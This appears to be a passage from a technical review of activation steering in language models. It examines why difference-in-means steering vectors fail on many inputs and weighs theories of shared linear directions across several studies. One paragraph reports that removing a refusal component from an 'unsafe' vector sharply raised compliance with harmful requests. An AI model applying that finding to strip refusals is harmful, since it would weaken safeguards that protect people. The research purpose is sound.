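The two copies of a prompt are identical up to the last letter, so subtraction removes the offset and much of what is specific to the question. But it doesn't remove the letter. In this example, the difference contains the step from "A" to "B" as well as the step from patience to impatience. Researchers therefore shuffle the options, so that the impatient answer is B in half of the questions and A in the other half. If $f$ is the direction for impatience and $l$ the step from "A" to "B", each difference is roughly

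$$d_i = a_i f \pm l + u_i$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of the feature and $u_i$ is whatever else differs. In a balanced dataset, the letter cancels out of the average, but it remains in every single difference.

According to Braun, Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs, whereas an earlier method had used a single pair such as "Love" and "Hate". They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in two chat versions of Llama 2. On average, the vectors shifted both multiple-choice answers and free text in the intended direction, but the size of the shift varied greatly between behaviours.

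### Averages that hide failures

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested the method much more broadly and looked at single inputs. They used 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Most of the datasets came from a collection in which a language model had written 1,000 questions for each behaviour or personality trait. They chose the best layer for each model on separate validation data and used that layer for all the datasets.

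Their basic measurement is the model's score for the answer that matches the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They computed this at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector, and fitted a straight line. The slope, called the "steerability", is positive when the vector works as intended and negative when it has the opposite effect.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset and was negative for some inputs in each. In several datasets, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way. A useless vector with small random effects would also be wrong about half the time, so these results don't show that the vector reliably reversed the behaviour on those inputs. But random effects don't explain why steerability had two separate peaks in some datasets, such as the one on impatience, or why one of those peaks was sometimes negative.

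One cause was the position of the answer. The model was easier to steer towards the matching answer when that answer was B in a dataset on accepting neutral changes to its goals, but when it was A in a dataset on self-awareness. In the many datasets that used "Yes" and "No", steering tended to work better when "Yes" was the matching answer, though this also varied between datasets.

Such a bias can make steering fail on half the inputs. Suppose a vector shifts the scores by 1 towards the answer that matches the behaviour and by 2 towards the letter B, and the matching answer is B on half the questions. The total shift towards the matching answer is +3 when that answer is B and −1 when it is A. The average shift is +1, even though the vector steers away from the behaviour on every question where the matching answer is A.

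Tan and colleagues had already balanced the positions in the training data, but this did not prevent the bias. They distinguish it from a model's ordinary preference for one letter, because here the *change* that steering produces depends on the letter. For some datasets, the letter and the word "Yes" or "No" explained much of the variation between inputs, but for others most of it was unexplained.

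Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets may have been too small or of poor quality, that the model may not represent these behaviours linearly, or that the model may represent what a researcher calls one behaviour as several separate ones. In the last case, the behaviour as the researcher defined it would not have the same direction across inputs.

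They also tested the vectors on prompts with an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on these too, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a limitation because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do. The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, which suggests that the behaviour, or the way the questions present it, matters more than the choice between these two models.

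### Measuring the agreement

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the activations. Using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the multiple-choice datasets, they made each vector at layer 13 from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun's thesis (completed in June 2025 and posted in February 2026) extends this work with the same model and datasets.

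Their measure of agreement is the mean cosine between the differences $d_i$ and the steering vector $s$. The table illustrates it with three invented sets of differences. Every difference has length 5.

| Set | Differences | Average | Cosines with the average | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | (5, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3) | (4.33, 0) | 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.87 |
| Scattered | (4, 3), (−3, 4), (3, −4) | (1.33, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
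| Reversed | (5, 0), (5, 0), (−5, 0) | (1.67, 0) | 1, 1, −1 | 0.33 |

The scattered and reversed sets have the same mean cosine, although the average is irrelevant to two of the three inputs in the scattered set and points the opposite way from one of the three in the reversed set. It therefore helps to look at the whole distribution of cosines, which Braun and colleagues plotted for groups of datasets. In the six datasets easiest to steer, the differences agreed well with the steering vector. In the six hardest, they were more spread out and some were perpendicular to it, which looks more like scatter than two opposed groups.

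Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement correlated with larger steering effects and with fewer inputs pushed the wrong way, and both rank correlations were statistically significant. This is useful because a researcher can compute the agreement from the training data before steering anything.

Braun's thesis also measured how quickly the steering vector settles down as one adds questions. For most datasets, a vector from 100 questions had a cosine above 0.9 with one from 500, and the vectors for easily steered behaviours settled sooner. But, as in the comparison of two halves of a dataset, an average can be stable even when the single differences hardly agree. If all the differences have the same length and each pair has a cosine of $r$, the cosine between the average of $m$ of them and the average of all $N$ is

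$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}\cdot\frac{1+(N-1)r}{1+(m-1)r}}$$

With $m = 100$ and $N = 500$, this reaches 0.9 when $r$ is only about 0.03. A single difference would then have a cosine of about 0.18 with the final vector. We can therefore learn about agreement from how quickly the vector settles, but not from whether it eventually does.

### Separation along the line between the means

The second predictor uses the activations themselves instead of their differences. Braun and colleagues drew a line through the average activation for matching answers and the average for non-matching answers, and projected every activation onto it. They rescaled the line so that the two averages lie at +1 and −1. To measure how well the two classes separate, they divided the distance between the averages by the typical spread within a class:

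$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

On the rescaled line, the distance between the class means is always 2. If both classes have a spread of 0.25, $d'$ is 8 and the classes barely overlap. With a spread of 1, $d'$ is 2, and about 16% of each class lies on the wrong side of the midpoint if the classes are normally distributed.

The two classes formed tight, separate clusters in the datasets that were easy to steer and overlapped in the others. Like the agreement, $d'$ correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with the share of inputs pushed the wrong way. Braun's explanation is that a fixed push can carry most activations from one cluster to the other when the clusters are compact, but not when they are broad and overlapping.

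Separation tests the same-direction assumption less directly than agreement does, because variation between questions can make separation poor even when the behaviour has one direction. Suppose three questions have non-matching answers at 0, 5 and 10 along the line and matching answers at 1, 6 and 11. Every difference is exactly 1 in the same direction, so the agreement is perfect, but the questions lie so far apart that $d'$ is only about 0.2.

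The thesis repeated the analysis with directions from logistic regression and from linear discriminant analysis, another method for separating two classes. Along these directions, the two classes had little or no overlap, even in the datasets that were hard to steer. This separation is only weak evidence that the model represents these behaviours linearly, because the thesis projected the same 1,000 activations it had used to find the directions. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of 1,000 points in that many dimensions. The datasets that were hard to steer still had a lower $d'$, which is more informative than the separation itself.

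Separation may be a less reliable guide outside these datasets. Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bas and Novak in which estimates based on separation did not consistently match the results of steering.

### Inconsistent direction or inconsistent magnitude

A steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount in the same direction, so it could fail if different inputs need different directions or different amounts. Braun's thesis compares these two explanations and concludes that inconsistent direction is the main cause of unreliability.

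In every dataset, the lengths of the differences had a roughly symmetric distribution with a single peak. After Braun divided the lengths by their dataset's average, the distributions looked much the same for behaviours that were easy to steer and those that were hard to steer. If inconsistent lengths made behaviours hard to steer, we would expect the lengths to vary more for those behaviours.

Dividing by the length of the steering vector instead gave very different results. The mean of this ratio is at least 1, because an average of vectors can't be longer than the average of their lengths. The mean ratio equals 1 only if the vectors all point the same way, and it grows as they cancel one another. The ratio was centred near 2 for the most steerable datasets, and its mean was above 4 for the least steerable.

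If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, the mean cosine would be exactly 1 divided by this ratio, as it is in the three invented sets. The lengths within a dataset varied only moderately, so the ratios correspond to mean cosines of roughly 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least steerable ones. Even for the most steerable behaviours, then, the differences are far from parallel. A mean cosine of 0.5 with the average implies a cosine of about 0.25 between the differences for two typical questions.

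This is good evidence that the *differences* point in inconsistent directions. It is harder to tell whether the *behaviour* does too, because each difference also contains the answer letter and other things. Suppose every input uses the same $f$, with length 1, and $l$ is perpendicular to it, with length 4. For a behaviour with strength 3, the differences are (3, 4) and (3, −4). They have length 5 and their average has length 3, so the ratio is 1.7, and their cosines with the average are 0.6. For a behaviour with strength 1, the differences have length 4.1 and their average has length 1, so the ratio is 4.1 and the cosines are 0.24.

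This toy model comes close to the reported pattern even though the behaviour's direction is the same for every prompt. It also fits Braun's observation that the more steerable datasets had longer differences on average. In the toy model, the weaker behaviour is harder to steer only because it is weak compared with everything else in the activations.

The same example weakens the evidence against inconsistent magnitude. If the strength of the behaviour varied from −1 to 3 between inputs, the length of the differences would vary only between 4 and 5. The differences can therefore have almost constant length even when the strength of the behaviour varies widely and changes sign.

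Subtracting the steering vector from each prompt's difference and examining the remainders could help to tell these possibilities apart. Two opposite groups of remainders, one for each answer letter, would fit a constant direction, but the two Braun studies do not report this analysis. The thesis treats the answer bias described by Tan and colleagues as an instance of a more general problem, that differences from single prompts point in different directions.

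Braun also notes that his results are correlations. Agreement, separation and successful steering might all have a single cause, such as the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. Confirming this would require controlling, during training, how a model represents a behaviour, which he considers infeasible at present.

### Seven ways to prompt the same behaviour

If the low agreement comes from the prompts rather than the behaviour, better prompts should raise it. Braun and colleagues therefore made vectors from seven types of prompt. Each type included one or more of the following: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples of showing or avoiding it. When the prompt had no filled-in letter, they recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

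No prompt type was clearly better than the others. All seven shifted the answers in the intended direction on average, but each pushed between 29% and 43% of the inputs the wrong way. On the six most steerable datasets, the average shift was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the prompt type. A shift of 2.12 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 8. Even on these datasets, between 9.5% and 22.5% of the inputs moved the wrong way, compared with about half on the six least steerable datasets.

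For the same dataset, vectors from different prompt types were quite different, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. The cosines were highest between prompts that shared several devices. Vectors from prompts without a filled-in letter had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another.

This change in direction is weaker evidence against the same-direction assumption than it first seems, even though the questions and the behaviour stay the same. The vectors come from different tokens, where the model is doing different things. It is predicting an answer at the end of the prompt and the closing bracket when it reaches the answer letter. The average for each type of prompt may also include effects specific to that type, such as those of the instruction's wording. A cosine of 0.25 is also far above chance in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

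Braun's thesis found that instructions and worked examples made the differences agree much more. When the prompt had an instruction and no filled-in letter, a vector from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs for most datasets. By the formula above, that requires a cosine of nearly 0.5 between two typical differences. Despite this higher agreement, these vectors did not steer more reliably.

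So agreement predicts which behaviours are easy to steer, but raising it by changing the prompts does not improve steering. This is probably because some of the added agreement comes from the prompts' wording rather than the behaviour. If every positive prompt begins with one instruction and every negative prompt with another, every difference includes the contrast between the two instructions. This makes the differences point in more similar directions, whether or not the behaviour itself has a consistent direction. Braun notes, however, that all the tests used the plain prompt format, so they may have favoured vectors from similar prompts.

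Braun concludes that steering is unreliable mainly because of how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data probably can't fix this. The comparison between datasets supports his conclusion, because the same datasets were easy or hard to steer with nearly every prompt type, and many of the correlations were above 0.8. But for single inputs, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative, so an input that one vector pushed the wrong way might respond well to another. If certain inputs represented the behaviour in the opposite direction, every vector that lies mostly along the behaviour's direction should fail on those same inputs. The failures therefore seem to depend at least partly on what else each vector contains.

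### Vectors that mix several concepts

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, argue that a difference in means usually combines several concepts. Their vectors included the difference between biomedical and general answers and the difference between unsafe and safe answers, and did not come from the multiple-choice datasets. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B at two depths each.

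To split a vector into parts, they matched each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts and took the difference. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network learned 16 directions and rebuilt each difference as a positively weighted sum of a few of them, four on average. They steered with each direction separately and had another language model describe the effect. After filtering, the biomedical vector in Qwen's later layer gave directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

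The effects of the original vectors are evidence that they are mixtures. Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the model on 128 varied instructions, had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each answer, and measured how similar these names were. For the ordinary difference in means, the average similarity was between 0.14 and 0.24 in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and depth. For the separated directions, it was between 0.29 and 0.55. In the eighth combination, the unsafe vector scored 0.50, above the average for its separated directions, because it was almost entirely about cyberattacks.

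A second experiment tested whether removing a component changes the vector's effect. Several unsafe vectors contained directions for refusing a request or calling it illegal. In Qwen's earlier layer, steering with the whole vector raised a score for compliance with harmful requests from 0.02 to 0.06, while steering without the refusal component raised it to 0.35. The refusal component had apparently been counteracting the rest of the vector. Removing the component had a much smaller effect in the other three settings, and practically none in one of them.

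Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not unique. It depends on the data and the number of directions. A simpler mathematical decomposition gave directions that were about as consistent but stood for different concepts. They also used language models to name, score and select the directions, and had no human labels to check them against. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the average contains separable parts than that these are the right parts.

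Each part of a mixture can still have a constant direction. As with the fantasy stories about elves and the retold myths, the same-direction assumption may fail for "unsafe" but hold for "hacking". The method can't confirm that it holds for the parts, because the autoencoder is designed to approximate every difference using the same fixed list of directions.

This account would also explain low agreement. If a behaviour has four equally common, perpendicular parts, and each question involves only one, every difference has a cosine of 0.5 with the average. With 16 parts, the cosine falls to 0.25. These cosines are close to the values that Braun's length ratios imply, but so are the values from the toy model with the answer letter, so the match is not evidence for either account.

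### One direction per concept, but a different setting for each input

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that goes further in separating unreliable steering from inconsistent directions. The theory assumes that every concept has one fixed direction, and attributes the variation between inputs to the other concepts that change at the same time.

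Suppose a researcher wants an answer to express some concept. Gao and colleagues consider the step from the activation behind the original answer to the activation behind a fluent answer that expresses the concept. This step is a sum of many concept directions, because a fluent answer usually requires other changes too. The directions overlap because there are more concepts than dimensions. The step is the axis of the "cylinder", and it is different for each input.

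A steering vector made from many examples won't lie exactly along the axis for a given input, so it will also have a component perpendicular to that axis. Gao and colleagues describe the most important perpendicular directions by a plane, and argue that where this component falls in the plane determines how well steering works. In some sectors it reinforces the target concept, and in others it promotes competing concepts.

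According to the theory, one can estimate the size of the sideways part from the axis, but can't predict whether it will help, because different combinations of concepts can produce the same step. For example, if three concepts in two dimensions have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the step (3, 4) could be 3 units of the first concept and 4 of the second, or 5 units of the third alone. A sideways push may help in one case and hurt in the other.

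The experiments used 100 concepts and two models, Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. For single inputs, Gao and colleagues searched for vectors that make the model produce a chosen target sentence, built a cylinder from them, and tried pushes all around it. Pushes into some sectors consistently made the target sentence more likely, and pushes into others made it less likely. These sectors stayed in roughly the same place as the push along the axis grew. This supports the idea that the effect of a sideways push depends on the input.

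In another test, they shrank the sideways part of ordinary steering vectors. The target concept then appeared only at higher steering strengths, and the text stayed coherent for longer. The theory predicts both effects, but many other theories would too, because shrinking one part of a vector weakens the steering overall.

The test most relevant to Braun's results compared pairs of inputs for the same concept. If the direction of an input's step determined how that input responds to steering, inputs with similar steps should start to express the concept at similar steering strengths. In Gemma, the correlation between the similarity of a pair's steps and the difference in these strengths was −0.034, which is not distinguishable from zero.

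That result and the finding that agreement predicts steering come from different comparisons. Braun compared whole datasets and found that behaviours with more consistent differences are easier to steer on average. Gao and colleagues compared individual inputs, and their result fits the mixed correlations between single inputs in Braun's thesis. Both findings can hold if agreement helps predict how easily a behaviour can be steered overall but is little help in predicting this for any one prompt. A correlation near zero is also weak evidence for a specific theory. Gao and colleagues used a language model to judge when the concept first appeared, and errors in that judgement would make any real relationship look weaker.

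If the theory is right, a steering vector can fail on an input even though the concept has the same direction in every input. Low cosines between inputs would not be evidence against a shared direction either, because they compare whole steps, which include all the other concepts. But the theory assumes the directions are fixed, and the experiments never estimate the concept's own direction separately in different kinds of input. The sectors and the near-zero correlation could look much the same if that direction changed from input to input.

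## Fifty concepts and the direction that best promotes each

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Or Shafran and Mor Geva computed, separately for each text, the direction that best promotes a given concept in the model's output. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they did not assume that every concept has a fixed direction. For the same concept, the direction they computed differed greatly from text to text.

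This is weaker evidence against the same-direction assumption than it seems, because the direction in which a model represents a concept can differ from the direction that best promotes the concept in the next word.

### From a push to a probability

Shafran and Geva chose 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, and 304 sentence openings, such as "The main takeaway is". GPT-4.1 mini completed every opening once for each concept and once neutrally. They measured how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to the concept's tokens, which are those that occur in the concept's sentences but never in the neutral ones. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, each at five depths.

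Adding a small vector $v$ to an activation changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. To a first approximation, the changes are $Jv$, where $J$ is a matrix of slopes that records how fast each token's score responds to each number in the activation. These slopes depend on the activation, so they differ between texts. Let $r$ be a list with a 1 for each of the concept's tokens and a 0 for every other token. The concept's probability then changes by approximately

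$$\operatorname{Cov}_p(r, Jv) = \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\operatorname{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where the covariance, the standard deviations and the correlation all weight each token by its current probability $p$.

The factor $\sigma_p(Jv)$ is the *capacity*, which measures how much the vector shifts the scores of plausible tokens relative to one another. It is zero if all the scores rise equally, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged. The *responsiveness*, $\sigma_p(r)$, doesn't depend on the vector. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of $q$, it equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 when $q$ is one half but only 0.01 when $q$ is 0.0001. The correlation is the *alignment*. It is high when the vector mainly raises the scores of the concept's tokens, and negative when it mainly raises those of other tokens.

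For example, suppose the possible next tokens are "green" (probability 0.2), "red" (0.3) and "car" (0.5), and the concept is green. A vector that raises the scores of both colours by 1 has a capacity of 0.5, a responsiveness of 0.4 and an alignment of 0.5. The product is 0.1, so the probability of "green" initially rises at a rate of 0.1 per unit of push. A vector that raises only "red" has an alignment of about −0.33, so it makes "green" less likely.

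In the real models, only a few directions had much capacity. The median effective number of directions that affected the output was between 23 (Qwen) and 47 (Llama), about 1% of the dimensions, and in early layers it was only 8 to 13. Responsiveness also restricted what steering could do. When steering was mild enough to keep the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already the most likely. Random vectors gave the same pattern. Steering therefore mostly raises the probability of words that already fit the text.

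To see how the factors combine, Shafran and Geva added difference-in-means vectors to activations on 16,000 passages of web text. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make a vector suppress its own concept.

Alignment can change within a single prompt. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the vector for green had an alignment of 0.88 on the word "green" and 0.14 on the last token. Adding the vector on "green" was predicted to change the probability that the model would answer "green" 3.2 times more than adding it on the last token, even though the output was more sensitive to changes at the last token.

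### One concept in eight texts

If $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which the concept's probability rises fastest, the direction with the best alignment is proportional to

$$v^* = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$$

The matrix $G$ measures how sensitive the output is to each direction ($v^\top G v$ is the squared capacity of $v$), and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The inverse favours directions that raise the probability of the concept's tokens while changing the rest of the output as little as possible. So $v^*$ has the highest correlation with the concept's tokens, but it doesn't necessarily raise their probability the most.

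Shafran and Geva computed this direction for every concept at up to 16 positions in each of the same eight neutral texts. In early layers, the directions for one concept were nearly perpendicular across texts. They became more similar in later layers, and were more alike than the directions for different concepts. But in most of the models, the cosines between directions for the same concept stayed below 0.2.

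Two directions with low cosine similarity might still have the same effect, so the researchers also applied each direction to a different text and measured its alignment there. In early layers, the transferred direction had on average less than 10% of the alignment of the direction computed for that text. In later layers, it had at most 40%.

Cosines of 0.1 or 0.2 are still far above chance, so the directions in the later layers are partly shared across texts. But these values are too low to suggest that a single vector would work about equally well on every text. This helps explain why a steering vector for a behaviour can succeed on one prompt and have the opposite effect on another.

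### Encoding a concept and promoting it

The experiment calculates what would introduce a concept into texts that lack it. It doesn't measure how a model represents the concept, although the abstract describes alignment as a match with the "context-specific representation of the concept". All eight texts were neutral, which made sense because even random directions are aligned with a concept in texts about it. But the same-direction assumption is about inputs in which the feature is present.

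The direction that best promotes a concept depends on which other words are likely. This would be true even after the last layer, where little more than a fixed matrix converts the activation into token scores. For example, this matrix might give "green" the vector (3, 1), "red" (3, 0) and "tea" (0, 0), where the first number represents colours in general and the second represents green in particular. After "The door is painted", the likely tokens are "green" and "red", and the best direction for promoting "green" is the difference between their vectors, (0, 1). After "She ordered a cup of", the likely tokens are "green" and "tea", and the best direction is (3, 1). The cosine similarity between these two directions is only 0.32, although the matrix is the same for both texts.

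The 50 concepts probably make this problem worse, because each has many tokens, some of which have little to do with the concept. An ordinary word counts as a concept's token if it happens to be missing from the neutral sentences. The direction that best promotes the concept in each text then depends on which of these words would fit there.

The inverse of $G$ can lower the cosines further. For example, the gradient $g$ could point along (1, 1) in two texts, while the output's squared sensitivities to the first and second coordinates are 10 and 1 in one text and 1 and 10 in the other. The best-aligned directions are then (0.1, 1) and (1, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.2, and each achieves about 33% of the best possible alignment in the other text. These numbers resemble the measurements from the later layers, yet a push along (1, 1) would raise the concept's probability equally in both texts. Truth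 probes fitted by logistic regression can point in different directions for a similar reason. The real gradients surely vary too, but we can't tell how much from the cosines between the best-aligned directions.

In the middle of the network, the remaining layers can also respond differently to the same change. A neuron in a later layer might compute

$$\max(0,\ \text{rain} + \text{outdoors} - 0.5)$$

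and promote words such as "umbrella". In an outdoor scene without rain, where "outdoors" is 1, a small push along the rain direction makes these words more likely. Indoors, the same push does nothing, because the sum stays below the threshold, and the calculation picks some other direction. The model could still represent rain with exactly the same vector in every text that mentions it.

One of the steering experiments fits this explanation. At every step, Shafran and Geva added a concept's difference-in-means vector only at the quarter of token positions where the product of the three factors was highest. This worked better than adding it at random positions in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average. The vector was the same throughout, so a single direction was usable as long as they added it at the right positions.

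Effective vectors can also differ when the concept and the context are the same. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on facts about things identified only by codenames, such as the distances from "City 12345" to other cities. A model can sometimes infer the city from these distances, although no training example names it. Wang and colleagues produced this ability by training a single vector and adding it to the activations on the codename.

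They compared the trained vector with an averaged one, which is the mean activation over many uses of the real name minus the activation on the codename. Both worked well in early layers, but their cosine similarity was very low. Vectors trained with different random seeds also had low cosine similarity with one another. Wang and colleagues plot these comparisons for a version of the task in which the codename stands for a numerical function, such as division by four.

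Random seeds can't explain why Shafran and Geva's directions differ from text to text, because their formula has one solution for each text. But varying the seed shows that two vectors can both promote a concept and have a low cosine similarity even when the concept's own direction can't have changed.

Wang and colleagues also found some evidence for constant directions. They fine-tuned the model with a small trainable adapter in one layer, which could add a different vector to each token. They then compared the vectors it added to the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The absolute cosine between any two of these vectors was almost always close to 1, so the adapter had learned to add vectors along one direction in both texts. However, absolute cosines can't rule out changes of sign, and two passages are a small sample.

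### Averages, probes and causal probes

Since so few directions affect the output, a probe can easily pick up directions that barely affect the later layers. Difference-in-means vectors had 90% more capacity than random vectors of the same length and 26% more than linear probes.

Shafran and Geva therefore trained what they call causal probes. They averaged the matrix $G$ over the training texts for a concept, took the 128 directions with the highest capacity, and restricted the probe to combinations of them. The steering score combines how clearly the concept appears with how fluent the text is, as judged by another language model. The median improvement in this score over ordinary probes was 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Causal probes were only slightly worse at detecting the concept, with a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes.

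The plain difference in means often steered about as well as the causal probes, so averaging already avoids most of the ineffective directions without computing $G$. The gains from restricting the probe to an averaged set of high-capacity directions also suggest that different texts share some of these directions, since the restriction would hardly have helped if they had none in common.

### Does the architecture force a shared direction?

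In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that transformers must represent features consistently. Their argument resembles Jorgensen's argument about attention heads, but they count the final matrix, which produces the token scores, as a second linear reader of the residual stream. They also assume that layers add to the stream and that the model uses the same parameters for every token.

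The theorem applies to features that occur in more than one context and that a fixed linear readout can recover. If $h(c)$ is the activation in context $c$ and $f(c)$ is the feature's value there, a vector $w$ must exist such that

$$w^\top h(c) = s(f(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c$$

for some function $s$. Two contexts with the same feature value then have the same dot product with $w$, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. Saurez and colleagues conclude that everything relevant to the feature lies in a subspace that is the same in all contexts. For a feature with only two values, they argue that this subspace is a single direction.

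The proof assumes much of its conclusion, because it starts from one readout $w$ that works in every context. The direction it keeps constant is also the one in which the model *reads* the feature. The earlier example with news and dialogue meets the theorem's condition because the readout (1, 1) works for both, even though the feature's directions, (1, 0) in news and (0, 1) in dialogue, are perpendicular. Averaging over 90% news and 10% dialogue would give (0.9, 0.1), which has a cosine of 0.78 with the readout. A different mix of texts would change the average but not the readout, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that averaging will find the right direction.

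The shared subspace can also have several dimensions. The weekdays lie on a circle in one fixed plane, as the theorem allows, but the direction of "one day later" within that plane depends on the starting day. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that they don't establish when a subspace reduces to a single direction.

The premises only partly cover the middle layers, where researchers usually average activations. The final matrix acts only on the output of the last layer. In the middle layers, the argument applies to what attention heads copy between tokens. It doesn't apply to the attention scores, which are not linear in the residual stream, and Saurez and colleagues say that features the model uses in this way may not be invariant. It also doesn't apply to the MLPs. Some MLP neurons could detect a feature along one direction in news and others along a different direction in dialogue, while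 both groups write the same result to the stream. The feature would then have a constant direction at the final matrix, although it had none a few layers earlier.

LayerNorm is a smaller problem. Saurez and colleagues prove that it turns a constant direction into another constant direction and only rescales the feature's strength by an amount that depends on the text. The readout therefore no longer gives exactly the same value in every context.

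In one experiment, a two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic, with an MLP in place of its linear output. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. The linear probe succeeded in exactly the runs where the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle. This supports the idea that reading activations linearly encourages linear representations. But it also shows that a model can do without them when an MLP reads the activations, which is a reason not to extend the theorem to middle layers.

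Their other experiments test whether a class's name gives the direction for its members. They took the activation for a name such as "Apple" and subtracted the average over all the class names in the task. They then classified descriptions that avoid the name, such as "The fruit associated with Newton's discovery of gravity", by finding the class vector with the largest dot product. The table gives the accuracy of the best attention head in two of their four models:

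| Task | Guessing | GPT-2 small | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six languages | 17% | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Six classes of animal | 17% | 25.4% | 84.2% |
| Four companies | 25% | 29.1% | 80.3% |
| Six emotions | 17% | 17.4% | 52.4% |

The LLaMA results are evidence for a shared component, because the vectors came from the names alone and still worked on quite different wording. In a related test on LLaMA3-8B, Saurez and colleagues compared each name's vector with the average vector for descriptions of each class. Depending on the task, the name was closer to its own class than to the others in 86% to 98% of attention heads. In both tests, a name only has to be nearer to the right class than to the wrong ones, so the match need not be close. The accuracies also come from the single head that did best.

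Saurez and colleagues regard the results as consistent across models, but GPT-2 small hardly beat guessing on three of the four tasks in the table. It may have learned too little about companies to represent them at all. That explanation fails for emotions, because the model's output probabilities favoured the right emotion for 49.8% of the sentences. GPT-2 small has the same linear components as LLaMA, so those components can't explain why the name's direction worked in LLaMA but not in GPT-2 small.

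### Fitting the intervention to the context

If the best push differs from text to text, a steering method that adapts to the text should do better than a fixed vector. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) built such a method in *MetaSteer*. They make small trained changes to four matrices in every attention layer: the query and key matrices, which determine the attention scores, and the value and output matrices, which transform what a head copies. Because attention depends on the text, the same changes shift the activations differently in different texts. They train the method once per model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers for many concepts, and apply it to new concepts without further training.

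On AxBench, a steering benchmark with scores from 0 to 2, MetaSteer scored between 1.51 and 1.62 in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, while the baseline scored between 0.97 and 1.53. MetaSteer also did better than the baseline in all six models on a test of steering towards a language. On a test of personality traits, it did slightly better in three models and slightly worse in three.

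However, Jafari and colleagues compared MetaSteer with the best method reported for each benchmark, which on AxBench was prompting rather than a fixed vector. The scores therefore show that MetaSteer steers well, but they don't measure how much it gains from adapting to the text.

Even if MetaSteer clearly beat a fixed vector, the result would be hard to interpret. MetaSteer changes every layer and learns from a large set of preferences, while a difference in means is one vector from a few hundred examples. MetaSteer also uses one set of trained changes for all the concepts, so the effect of those changes must vary with the input for the model to respond to whichever concept the user requests. This would be true even if every concept had a constant direction.

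A comparison of directions for 150 concepts by Jafari and colleagues is more relevant. For each concept, they averaged the shifts that MetaSteer causes in the activations and computed the cosine between this average and the vector from contrastive activation addition. The two were more similar for concepts that change the whole text, such as its language or output format, than for concepts such as how an argument develops. This is plausible, since steering towards French requires much the same change in every sentence, while developing an argument requires different changes at different points.

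However, Jafari and colleagues averaged over texts before computing the cosines, so the cosines don't test the same-direction assumption. A low cosine means that two averages point in different directions, and they note that it doesn't rule out some other fixed direction. The cosine could also be high even if the shifts differed greatly between texts. One could test whether those differences matter by replacing each text's shift with the concept's average shift and measuring how much of the steering effect remains.

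## Averaged concept vectors in larger models

Jorgensen warned in 2023 that averaging might stop working in larger models. Researchers have since used this method, or similar ones, on models far larger than GPT-2 XL, often with useful results. How strongly these results support the same-direction assumption depends on what the researchers averaged and how they measured success.

### A vector from a single prompt

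*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses one of the simplest methods. Its main model is Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each activation. The researchers computed vectors for 500 concepts. For bread, they gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation on the last token before the model's reply, and subtracted the average activation over 100 baseline words.

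In the notation for mean-centring, the activation for concept $c$ is $a_c f_c + b + v_c$, and the recipe gives

$$x_c - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}} \approx a_c f_c + (v_c - \bar{v})$$

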